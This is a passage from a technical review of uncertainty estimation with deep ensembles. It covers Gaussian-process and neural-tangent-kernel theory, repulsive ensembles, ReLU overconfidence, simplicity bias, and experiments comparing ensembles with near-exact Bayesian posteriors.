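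Log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, rewards probabilities of the right size. But it combines accuracy and confidence in one number, so an ensemble can improve it just by classifying better. When computed one input at a time, it also depends only on the averaged prediction, so all three ensembles in the table get the same score.

Calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. If an ensemble is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so the result depends partly on the choice of bins. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class. Calibration,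 too, depends only on the averaged prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg add that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift, and recommend testing ensembles on increasingly corrupted images. Neither calibration nor log-likelihood can be computed for a photograph from outside the known classes, because it has no correct label among them.

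## Theory of what ensemble spread represents

Measuring how much an ensemble's members differ does not show how much they should differ. Theorists therefore compare ensembles with Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty they can compute exactly. They also study simplified networks in which they can trace the spread to its source. Depending on the simplification, that source can be the random functions the networks started from or the limited size of each network.

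### The Gaussian process as a standard

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A high covariance means that observing one value reveals a lot about the other. After someone observes labels $Y$ at the training inputs $X$ without noise, the value at a new input $x$ has this posterior mean and variance:

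$$\mu(x)=k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}Y,\qquad r^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x)$$

Here $k(x,X)$ is the vector of covariances between $x$ and each training input, and $k(X,X)$ is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs. The variance $r^2(x)$ is the prior variance, $k(x,x)$, minus the reduction due to the data.

Suppose there is one training input and the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. The posterior variance is 0 at the training input, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Farther out it approaches 1, its value before any data. People want ensembles to behave this way, with members that agree near the data and increasingly disagree away from it.

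The variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the training inputs lie and on the choice of kernel, but not on the training labels. A kernel that falls off more slowly would give less uncertainty at the same distance from the training data, so a Gaussian process is a standard for uncertainty only relative to its prior.

### Very wide networks

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) derives how an ensemble of extremely wide networks behaves when gradient descent trains each member on squared error.

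1. Before training, a wide network's output is a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, the initial function $f_0$ is a draw from a Gaussian process. Call its kernel $K$.
2. In a wide network, training moves each weight only slightly. The output therefore changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights, $f_t(x)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_0)$, where the gradient $\nabla f_0(x)$ lists how strongly the output at $x$ responds to each weight.
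3. A weight change that corrects an error at one input also shifts the output at others. The size of the shift depends on how much their gradients overlap, $\Theta(x,x')=\nabla f_0(x)\cdot\nabla f_0(x')$. This is the neural tangent kernel. As the width goes to infinity, it becomes the same for every random seed and stays constant during training.
4. Training continues until the network fits every label, which gives

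$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$$

The bracket contains the initial function's errors on the training data. At a training input, the correction cancels the error exactly, so every member predicts the label. At an input whose gradient overlaps little with those of the training inputs, the correction is small, so each member keeps roughly its own random initial value and the members disagree.

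These differences are not quite those of a Gaussian process posterior. Take a single training input $x_1$ with label $y$, and suppose that the initial function has variance 1 at both $x_1$ and $x$, with correlation $\kappa$ between them. Let $\rho=\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ be the fraction of the correction at $x_1$ that carries over to $x$. Then $f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\rho\,(y-f_0(x_1))$, and its variance across random seeds is

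$$1-2\rho\kappa+\rho^2=(1-\kappa^2)+(\rho-\kappa)^2$$

The term $1-\kappa^2$ is the exact posterior variance under the kernel $K$. The term $(\rho-\kappa)^2$ appears because gradient descent carries over a fraction $\rho$ of the correction, whereas Bayes' rule would carry over a fraction $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.8$ and $\rho=0.6$, the posterior variance is 0.36 and the ensemble's variance is 0.40.

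$K$ and $\Theta$ are not multiples of each other except in special cases, such as networks with no nonlinearity and no bias terms. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. Training only the final layer would give exact posterior samples, but the earlier layers would learn nothing. To check the formula, they trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. On inputs between two training examples, the mean and variance of the outputs followed the prediction closely throughout training. The final distribution was similar to the exact Bayesian one, but noticeably different.

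He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, traced the mismatch to missing randomness. The tangent kernel $\Theta$ is the sum of $K$, which comes from the final layer, and $\Theta-K$, which comes from all earlier layers. The initial function has only the covariance $K$. They therefore add to each member a random function with covariance $\Theta-K$ that stays fixed during training. The sum starts as a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$, and after training it is an exact posterior sample under that prior. In the example above, if $\Theta$ equals 2 at both inputs, the variance at $x$ becomes $2(1-0.6^2)=1.28$.

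He and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds in general for very wide networks and very large ensembles. A plain deep ensemble spreads at least as much as the posterior with kernel $K$ and at most as much as the posterior with kernel $\Theta$. Whether plain ensembles disagree too little therefore depends on which prior they are compared with, and the training data do not determine which prior to use. They accept that nobody can say in general when the larger spread is better, because real models never match their assumptions exactly, but they expect it to help when test data differ from training data.

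Their experiments partly support this. On records of flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones on flights soon after the training period, but their performance deteriorated less on later flights. They also trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits mixed with letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with more than 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had over 15% lower error than the alternatives, but about 0.2% more error on the digits. When they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, the advantage disappeared. The results also depended on a scaling constant for the labels, which could be adjusted to improve performance on unfamiliar inputs while worsening it on familiar ones.

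### What a shared dataset hides

The labels enter the infinite-width formula through the term $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$, which is identical for every member. If noise changed a label, every member's prediction would shift by the same amount, and their spread would stay the same.

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, separate these two sources of variation. For a network's prediction $h(x)$ after training on a random dataset $D$,

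$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h(x)\mid D)\big]$$

The variance of the conditional mean is data variability, or how much the average network would change with a new dataset. The average conditional variance is procedural variability, which comes from random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Averaging $m$ networks that share a dataset divides procedural variability by $m$ but does not change data variability. Because the networks in a deep ensemble share a dataset, their spread estimates only procedural variability.

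In the example with one training input, suppose the label has noise of variance 0.5. Repeating the experiment would change every member's prediction at that input by as much as it changed the label, so the variance there is 0.5 across datasets but zero within the ensemble. At $x$, data variability is $0.6^2\times0.5=0.18$, which the ensemble's variance of 0.40 does not include.

The split is an identity that holds for any training procedure. Huang et al.'s original estimation methods needed stronger assumptions, which they described in a 2023 note as too restrictive in practice. He et al. deal with label noise by giving each member its own noisy copy of the labels and penalising movement away from its starting weights, a technique taken from work on randomised priors. The members therefore differ in the data they fit as well as in their starting weights.

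### Repulsion between members

Another way to bring an ensemble closer to a posterior is to let its members interact during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes similar members apart. Let $s(w_i,w_j)$ be a similarity score that is high when two members' weights are close. Each training step then changes the weights $w_i$ of member $i$ by a small multiple of

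$$\nabla\log P(w_i\mid D)\;-\;\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}s(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j s(w_i,w_j)}$$

The gradient of $\log P(w_i\mid D)$ moves the member towards weights with higher posterior probability, as training with a penalty on large weights does. The fraction estimates the direction in which the members are most crowded, and subtracting it moves the member away from the others.

To see why this can recover the posterior, suppose the posterior for a single weight is a bell curve with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary training pulls a member with weight $w$ towards zero with a force of $w/\sigma^2$, so every member ends at the peak and the spread is zero, however wide the posterior is. If the members form a bell curve with mean zero and variance $v$, repulsion pushes each one outwards with a force of $w/v$. The two forces balance when $v=\sigma^2$, which is the correct spread. D'Angelo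 and Fortuin show that the same balance holds for posteriors of any shape, provided there are infinitely many members and the crowding estimate becomes exact.

Without repulsion, the members of a deep ensemble can differ only because the posterior for a real network has many peaks and random starts lead to different ones. In a related paper on Stein variational methods, which also use repulsion, D'Angelo and colleagues obtain the plain deep ensemble as the special case in which members do not interact. They note that, given unlimited training time, adding noise of the right size to the training steps can make even a small interacting ensemble sample from the posterior.

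Pushing the members' weights apart does not necessarily make their predictions differ, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between the functions that the members compute. In a one-dimensional problem with two clusters of data, plain ensembles and weight repulsion failed to capture the uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Function repulsion closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the reference for the true posterior. Comparing two networks on every possible input is impossible, so the method compares their predictions on a batch of training inputs. The repulsion therefore acts directly on inputs where fitting the labels pushes the members to agree, and changes predictions on unfamiliar inputs only indirectly.

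The table shows how well D'Angelo and Fortuin's ensembles distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones, using either the entropy of the average prediction or the disagreement between members. The ranges cover three ways of estimating how crowded the members are.

| Training images and unfamiliar images | Score | AUROC, plain ensemble | AUROC, function repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing; handwritten digits | Entropy | 95.8% | 96.9–97.1% |
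| Clothing; handwritten digits | Disagreement | 97.5% | 97.8–98.0% |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | Entropy | 84.3% | 79.1–79.5% |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | Disagreement | 73.6% | 75.2–75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, repulsion made disagreement a better detector of out-of-distribution inputs but made entropy a worse one, and the plain ensemble's entropy was the best detector. Accuracy also fell, from 85.6% to slightly below 85%. On the clothing images, an ensemble without repulsion whose members differed in their training settings did about as well as the repulsive ones. The theoretical guarantee needs infinitely many members, and these results give little reason to expect it to hold for a small ensemble.

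*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists later methods that apply repulsion to the members' internal features or to the gradients of their outputs with respect to the input. Researchers still disagree on whether an ensemble needs repulsion to count as Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis in which ensembles need joint training and an explicit diversity term to be Bayesian, but argues that plain ensembles already are, with a very flexible prior learned from the data. This interpretation does not determine how much members should disagree, because a prior fitted to the training data can favour whichever functions training happened to find.

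### Spread as a lack of capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a less favourable conclusion about ensemble spread from a different simplified network. Their random-feature model predicts

$$h(x)=\frac{\theta_1\,\phi(\omega_1,x)+\theta_2\,\phi(\omega_2,x)+\dots+\theta_D\,\phi(\omega_D,x)}{\sqrt D}$$

Each feature $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ has random parameters $\omega_i$ that stay fixed, like the incoming weights of an untrained hidden unit. Training adjusts only the coefficients $\theta_i$. With more features than training examples ($D>N$), many settings of the coefficients fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Ensemble members share the training data and differ only in their random features.

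As $D$ grows, a single model's prediction approaches the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, $h_\infty(x)=k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}Y$, where $k(x,x')$ is the average of $\phi(\omega,x)\,\phi(\omega,x')$ over the random parameters. Dern and colleagues' central theorem is that an infinite ensemble of finite models makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. They split the features at a new input into a part that can be predicted from the features at the training inputs and a remainder. The first part gives $h_\infty(x)$, and the remainder should average out to zero.

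The remainder averages to zero when the features are Gaussian, because it is then independent of the features at the training inputs. The theorem covers a much broader class of features, for which the remainder is uncorrelated with the features at the training inputs but can still depend on them, so the equality can fail. Suppose there is one training input with label 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 1 on the training input and −2 on the new input, or 2 on the training input and 1 on the new input. The products are −2 and 2, so $k$ is zero between the two inputs and the infinitely wide model predicts 0. A model with two features predicts −2 with probability 1/4 (both features are of the first kind), 0.5 with probability 1/4 (both are of the second kind), and 0 with probability 1/2 (one is of each kind). The infinite ensemble of these models therefore predicts −0.375.

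This gap shrinks quickly with width. With 200 features, the average prediction in the example is about −0.002, and the standard deviation across models is about 0.06. The equality is therefore a good approximation for wide models. This agrees with the experiments, in which Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 models with 200 features each, all fitted to the same six points, and saw no difference from the infinitely wide model.

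If the ensemble's average equals $h_\infty(x)$, its variance has a simple interpretation:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

The spread is the expected squared change in a member's prediction as its capacity grows without limit. It gives no information about whether the infinitely wide model is correct. Abe and colleagues had earlier found a similar link between ensemble variance and capacity in image classifiers.

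For Gaussian features, the variance has an exact formula when $D>N+1$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1},\qquad \|h_\infty\|^2=Y^{\top}k(X,X)^{-1}Y$$

The factor $r^2(x)$ is the Gaussian process posterior variance, so the spread varies across inputs as a Bayesian would want. But its overall size also depends on $D$ and the scale of the labels, neither of which affects $r^2(x)$. With six training examples, raising $D$ from 200 to 2,000 changes the denominator from 193 to 1,993 and cuts the variance about tenfold, even though the data are the same. Doubling every label quadruples the variance.

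The formula also shows why ensembling gains little over enlarging one model. The average of five members with 200 features each has a variance of $r^2(x)\|h_\infty\|^2/965$, and one model with all 1,000 features has a variance of $r^2(x)\|h_\infty\|^2/993$. Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of real neural networks and single larger networks also had nearly equal prediction error when trained on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices.

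The proportionality to $r^2(x)$ breaks for features built from ReLUs, the most common nonlinearity. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With low-dimensional inputs, a feature's values on enough training inputs can determine its parameters and thus its value everywhere, so the remainder is not independent of those values. In the experiment with six points and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble's variance and the posterior variance differed substantially in shape, so rescaling the spread would not make it match the Gaussian process standard.

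As width grows, the spread vanishes in Dern and colleagues' models but persists in Lee and colleagues' networks, because only the latter start training from a random function, $f_0$. Dern and colleagues' models start from zero coefficients, so if every training label is zero, each model predicts zero everywhere and the spread is zero. In Lee and colleagues' networks, the variance in the earlier example would still be 0.40 with a zero label, because it comes from $f_0$ and does not depend on the label. Variation due to random features disappears with width in both settings, leaving the initial functions as the only possible source of disagreement.

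An ordinary deep ensemble has both sources of spread. Which one contributes more depends on the networks' width and on how large their initial outputs are compared with the labels, and developers usually set both for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. If the initial outputs are small, making the networks wider should reduce disagreement even when the training data don't determine the answer. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* studies this effect in trained networks.

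### Far from the training data

Classifiers add a complication because they convert scores into probabilities. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves outwards from the origin in a straight line eventually stays in one region. There, the gap between the two highest scores normally grows linearly with distance, so confidence approaches 100%, as it does in the two-class classifier described earlier.

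Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from the data in almost every direction, so long as no two classes have identical slopes in an outer region. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, only moves the problem farther out. The problem arises because the scores extrapolate linearly. In a radial basis function network, where each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, all scores fade to zero far away and the probabilities approach an even split.

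The same reasoning applies to each member of an ensemble. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) considers an input in which one feature, such as a laboratory value in a patient's record, grows without limit. Under a mild condition on the slopes, every member's probabilities converge to fixed values. The variance, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information therefore converge too, and moving the input farther away no longer raises them.

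If each member becomes certain of one class as the input moves away from the training data, the mutual information approaches a limit that depends only on how many members predict each class. With ten members, the limit is 0.61 nats if seven predict one class and three predict another, and zero if all ten agree. Once the members are nearly certain, moving the input farther away barely changes the mutual information.

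Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs. Their theorem shows that uncertainty is not guaranteed to keep rising with distance, but a constant 0.61 could still be well above the usual value on familiar inputs. Detection then depends on whether the members disagree, which the theorem does not settle. In their experiment with two crescent-shaped clouds of points, a plain ensemble had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ.

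The spread of an exact posterior over ReLU classifiers would level off in the same way, because the argument applies to each network in the posterior. The levelling off comes from converting outputs to probabilities. Regression has no such conversion, so the predictions of members that extrapolate linearly with different slopes keep moving apart, and their variance grows with the square of the distance from the training data.

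### Networks that learn features

The infinite-width theory describes lazy learning, in which the hidden layers barely change during training. Random-feature models don't train their features at all. Practical networks usually adapt their hidden layers to the task, and ensemble members may adapt them differently.

In the infinite-width limit, every member has the same tangent kernel, so all of them learn the same mixture of colour and shape from the labelled red squares and blue circles described earlier. They can disagree about a blue square only because of differences that remain from their initial functions. The members cannot split into groups, with seven learning to rely on colour and three on shape, for example. The theory therefore cannot show whether practical networks would split this way, or whether simplicity bias would lead all of them to rely on colour.

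Practical networks follow the lazy description to varying degrees. Lee and colleagues found good agreement for a very wide residual network, a standard image architecture, trained on all of CIFAR-10 with squared error. But the mismatch grew with the size of the dataset, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it could become much worse late in training. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may operate far from this regime. Dern and colleagues' tests on neural networks compared average predictions and errors, so they support the link between ensembles and larger models more directly than the interpretation of the variance.

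The results on ReLU extrapolation hold for whatever weights training produces, so they do not assume lazy learning. However, they only describe inputs sufficiently far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far away and the theorem does not directly apply. A photograph of an unknown object, or a blue square, lies inside that range, where the ensemble members' predictions depend on the features they learned.

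## Experiments where the right answer or the right uncertainty is known

Theory does not settle which features practical networks learn, and ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether ensemble members disagree enough, because the right uncertainty for each input is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing the task themselves. If they generate the data from a known function, they can compare the spread of an ensemble's predictions with its errors. If the network is small, they can compute its posterior almost exactly and use that as the standard. They can also make two features agree in every training example. The training data then give no reason to prefer either feature, so if an ensemble is confident about an example where the features disagree, its confidence does not come from the data.

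### Gaps between clusters of data

One of the simplest tests is to fit a curve to two separate clusters of points. The data hardly constrain the curve between the clusters, so the error bars should be narrow at the clusters and wide in the gap. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried this with noisy points from a sine wave and networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave error bars of the right shape. Mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation to the posterior that gives each weight an independent bell curve, gave error bars about as wide at the clusters as in the gap.

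This happens because mean-field inference draws each weight independently. A ReLU network with a single input computes a line of straight segments joined at kinks. Suppose the data are 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. The line can stay at 0 until a kink at $x=0.2$ and then rise with a slope of 1.25, or stay at 0 until $x=0.6$ and then rise with a slope of 2.5. Both lines fit the data, but at $x=0.6$ the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0. If the kink moves to 0.6 while the slope stays at 1.25, the line only reaches 0.5 at $x=1$ and misses the second data point. Uncertainty between the data points therefore requires weights that vary together. With independent weights, mean-field inference can keep fitting the data only by giving up most of the variation.

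For one kind of network, Foong and colleagues prove that wider error bars in the gap are impossible. Suppose the hidden layer has fixed weights and only the output weights $W_i$ and the constant $b$ are uncertain. If these are independent, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(y(x)\big)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(W_i)\,\phi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(b)$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and $\phi$ is the ReLU. Each squared ReLU is flat and then rises as a parabola, which makes it a convex function of $x$, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. The network therefore cannot be less certain in the gap than at both clusters.

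*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) repeats the test with clusters in five dimensions. The exact Gaussian process was more uncertain between the clusters than at them, but mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout were often more confident between them. In response, *Liberty or Depth* (2020) reports that deeper mean-field networks do become more uncertain in the gap, though less so than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

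Deep ensembles do not have this restriction. Training fits all of a member's weights together, so one member can have its kink at 0.2 and another at 0.6, each with the right slope. Whether this happens depends on which solutions training finds. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's version of the two-cluster problem, plain ensembles, whose members are trained independently, also had too little spread in the gap, although an ensemble could have represented the right uncertainty.

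Foong and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data, using nine standard regression datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input variable, trained on the lowest and highest thirds, and tested on the middle third. The table shows the average log-likelihood per test example for two of the datasets, one on the energy efficiency of buildings and one on ship propulsion.

| Method | Energy, random test set | Energy, middle third | Ships, random test set | Ships, middle third |
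|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −1.1 | −104.5 | 5.5 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field inference | −0.8 | −100.2 | 5.8 | −385.3 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −15.7 |

For a bell curve of fixed width, a fall from 5.5 to −260 corresponds to typical errors of about 23 predicted standard deviations. The linearised Laplace method, which fits one bell curve around a single trained network but lets the weights vary together, avoided the worst failures. On three other datasets, a single network did about as well as the Bayesian methods on the middle third, so a gap in the inputs does not always require much uncertainty. The comparison did not include deep ensembles.

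### Comparison with a near-exact posterior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compute a reference posterior for a more realistic image classifier, a 20-layer residual network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior. In each round, the method gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. Given enough time, the accepted positions are samples from the exact posterior.

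Every small step requires a pass through the whole training set, here 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised chips and about 70,000 steps per sample. Three separate runs gave 720 samples and took over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training of one network. Nobody can prove that such runs have covered the whole posterior, but on most test images the predictions from a single run varied nearly as much as those from all three together.

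They then compared the posterior's averaged predictions with those of a deep ensemble of 50 networks. In the table, agreement is the share of images on which a method's top choice matches the posterior's. The first row compares one sampling run with the other two, which shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of distortion at various intensities.

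| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The ensemble's probabilities also differed from the posterior's. Turning one prediction into the other would require moving an average of 0.115 of the probability between classes on ordinary images and 0.220 on corrupted ones, compared with 0.074 and 0.133 between sampling runs. The ensemble therefore matched the posterior less well on corrupted images, although it came about as close as some methods designed to sample from it.

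On ordinary test images, the ensemble was also more confident than the posterior, so it expressed too little uncertainty by the Bayesian standard. But the posterior was less confident than its accuracy justified, and the ensemble was better calibrated. This comparison used the entropy of the averaged predictions, which does not separate disagreement between members from the uncertainty in each member's own predictions.

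On corrupted images, the posterior's 720 networks together were no more accurate than a single ordinary network and six percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble. But the posterior was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images by the low confidence of its predictions. Its AUROC was 85.7% on CIFAR-100 images and 88.1% on house numbers, against 85.3% for the ensemble on both.

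Izmailov and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the individual posterior samples, which fit the training data less closely than ordinarily trained networks do. Averaging the samples' predictions makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. When they added strong noise to handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network still classified nearly 60% correctly, while a single posterior sample classified only about 20% correctly. The gap closed when they raised the posterior to the power of 1,000, which keeps the samples close to the best-fitting weights.

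*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) tests small networks on corrupted images and on images from other sources, and likewise concludes that Bayesian networks are not robust to such shifts. This can happen when a pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel have no effect on the training loss, so they are as random under the posterior as under the prior. If noise brightens the pixel in a test image, these weights add a different random amount to the scores of each sampled network. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero, so the pixel has little effect.

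The sampled networks' disagreement is reasonable in one sense, because the data do not settle what a lit pixel implies about the digit. A person knows that a stray lit pixel is irrelevant to which digit the image shows, but the standard prior does not include this knowledge. Izmailov and colleagues also tested a case where the prior was correct by construction. They drew a curve from the model's own prior and generated data from it in three clusters. The posterior was uncertain away from the data, and the true curve stayed within three standard deviations of the posterior mean.

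### Cues that always coincide in training

The dataset of red squares and blue circles described earlier has two equally good cues. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets of this kind with a precise measure of how simple each cue is. A simple cue is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single boundary separates them. For a more complex cue, called a 5-slab, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so a classifier needs four boundaries. Their main dataset has one simple cue and 49 independent 5-slab cues, and each cue alone predicts the label perfectly.

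To find out which cues a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of one group of cues among the test examples. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues at once had no effect, even on the distribution of the networks' scores. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 complex cues. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy on the complex ones, so they were able to learn them.

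The same thing happened with images. Each image in one class showed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other showed a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image architectures relied only on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Such a network would assign a zero above a truck to the first class with full confidence.

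Shah and colleagues prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, trained on one simple cue, one 3-slab cue and many irrelevant inputs. In the 3-slab cue, one class sits at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1. The two sides cancel, so the cue has no average correlation with the label and at first does not push its weights in a consistent direction. The simple cue is correlated with the label, so its weights grow until the network classifies the examples correctly. The loss is then close to zero, and the weights on the slab cue get little further training. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) extends the proof to a general class of datasets that a linear boundary can separate.

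Ensembles of independently trained networks did somewhat better than single networks, but they still ignored every complex cue. Ensembling helped more when all the cues were equally simple. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles gain accuracy in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on test data.

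The order of preference described earlier, from colour to size, shape and orientation, comes from Scimeca, Oh and colleagues' *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They trained three kinds of network on drawings in which all four cues predicted one of three labels perfectly, then tested them on drawings that mixed the cues. For each cue, they measured how often the network gave the label it implied. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue.

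Scimeca and colleagues trained each kind of network from ten random starts and reported averages. For feedforward networks and vision transformers, the average was near 100% for colour and 33.3% for the other cues. If even one network in ten had relied on another cue, the average for colour would have been at most 93.3%. So practically every run relied on colour, and an ensemble of these networks would be unanimous about a drawing whose colour and shape imply different labels. Residual networks also relied mostly on colour but made some use of the other cues. When colour varied at random in the training data, size became the dominant cue.

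The preference was weaker in photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age coincided. Networks of all three kinds tended to use ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated, and the three together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy. These averages do not determine how much the members of an ensemble would disagree. Suppose two networks each follow ethnicity on 70% of the photographs in which the cues conflict. With two classes, they could disagree on none of these photographs, if they depart from ethnicity on the same ones, or on as many as 60%, if they never depart from it on the same one.

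Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to the number of solutions that exist for each cue. They estimated a cue's complexity by the size of the smallest network that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theory holds that randomly chosen weights are exponentially less likely to give a complex function than a simple one. Consistent with this, networks that used shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour when their weights were disturbed enough and training was restarted. Networks that used colour kept using it even after large disturbances.

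If solutions based on colour fill most of the weight space, an exact posterior may agree with the unanimous ensemble. Suppose these solutions have a thousand times as much prior probability as those based on shape. Both kinds fit the training data perfectly, so the data leave this ratio unchanged, and colour solutions get about 99.9% of the posterior probability. A person who knows that either cue could be the intended one would want far more disagreement. Better sampling would not produce it, because the prior already favours colour.

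### Random functions that keep members apart

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generates the right answers with a random neural network. The network takes two numbers as input and gives the probabilities of two classes. The testbed draws labels from these probabilities, trains each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples, and compares the method's predictions with the true probabilities. Because the generator can produce unlimited new problems, there is no fixed test set to tune a method to.

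The table shows the loss (the KL divergence of the predictions from the true probabilities) for one input at a time and for ten inputs jointly. Only the joint loss can distinguish an ensemble whose members disagree from one whose members all make the same uncertain prediction.

| Method | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
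| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

All the methods did about equally well on predictions for one input. On joint predictions for ten inputs, the plain ensemble was barely better than a single network, and adding members beyond ten did not help much. Plots showed that this was because the ensemble's members had similar boundaries between the classes. Randomized prior functions cut the joint loss by about a quarter and came close to Monte Carlo sampling, which needed far more computation.

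A randomized prior function is a second network with random weights that never change. Member $m$ predicts

$$f_m(x)=g_m(x)+\beta\,p_m(x)$$

where $g_m$ is the part that training adjusts, $p_m$ is the fixed random function and $\beta$ sets its scale. At a training input, $g_m$ learns whatever correction makes the sum match the label, so the members agree. Elsewhere, nothing trains $g_m$ to cancel $p_m$, and each member keeps some of its own random function.

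For example, suppose that the label at a training input is 2, $\beta$ is 1, and two members have random functions that equal 1 and −1 there. Their trained parts learn to output 1 and 3, so both members predict 2. At a distant input, the random functions equal −1 and 1. If the trained parts still output 1 and 3, the members predict 0 and 4. He et al. use the same technique to make very wide networks match a Gaussian process.

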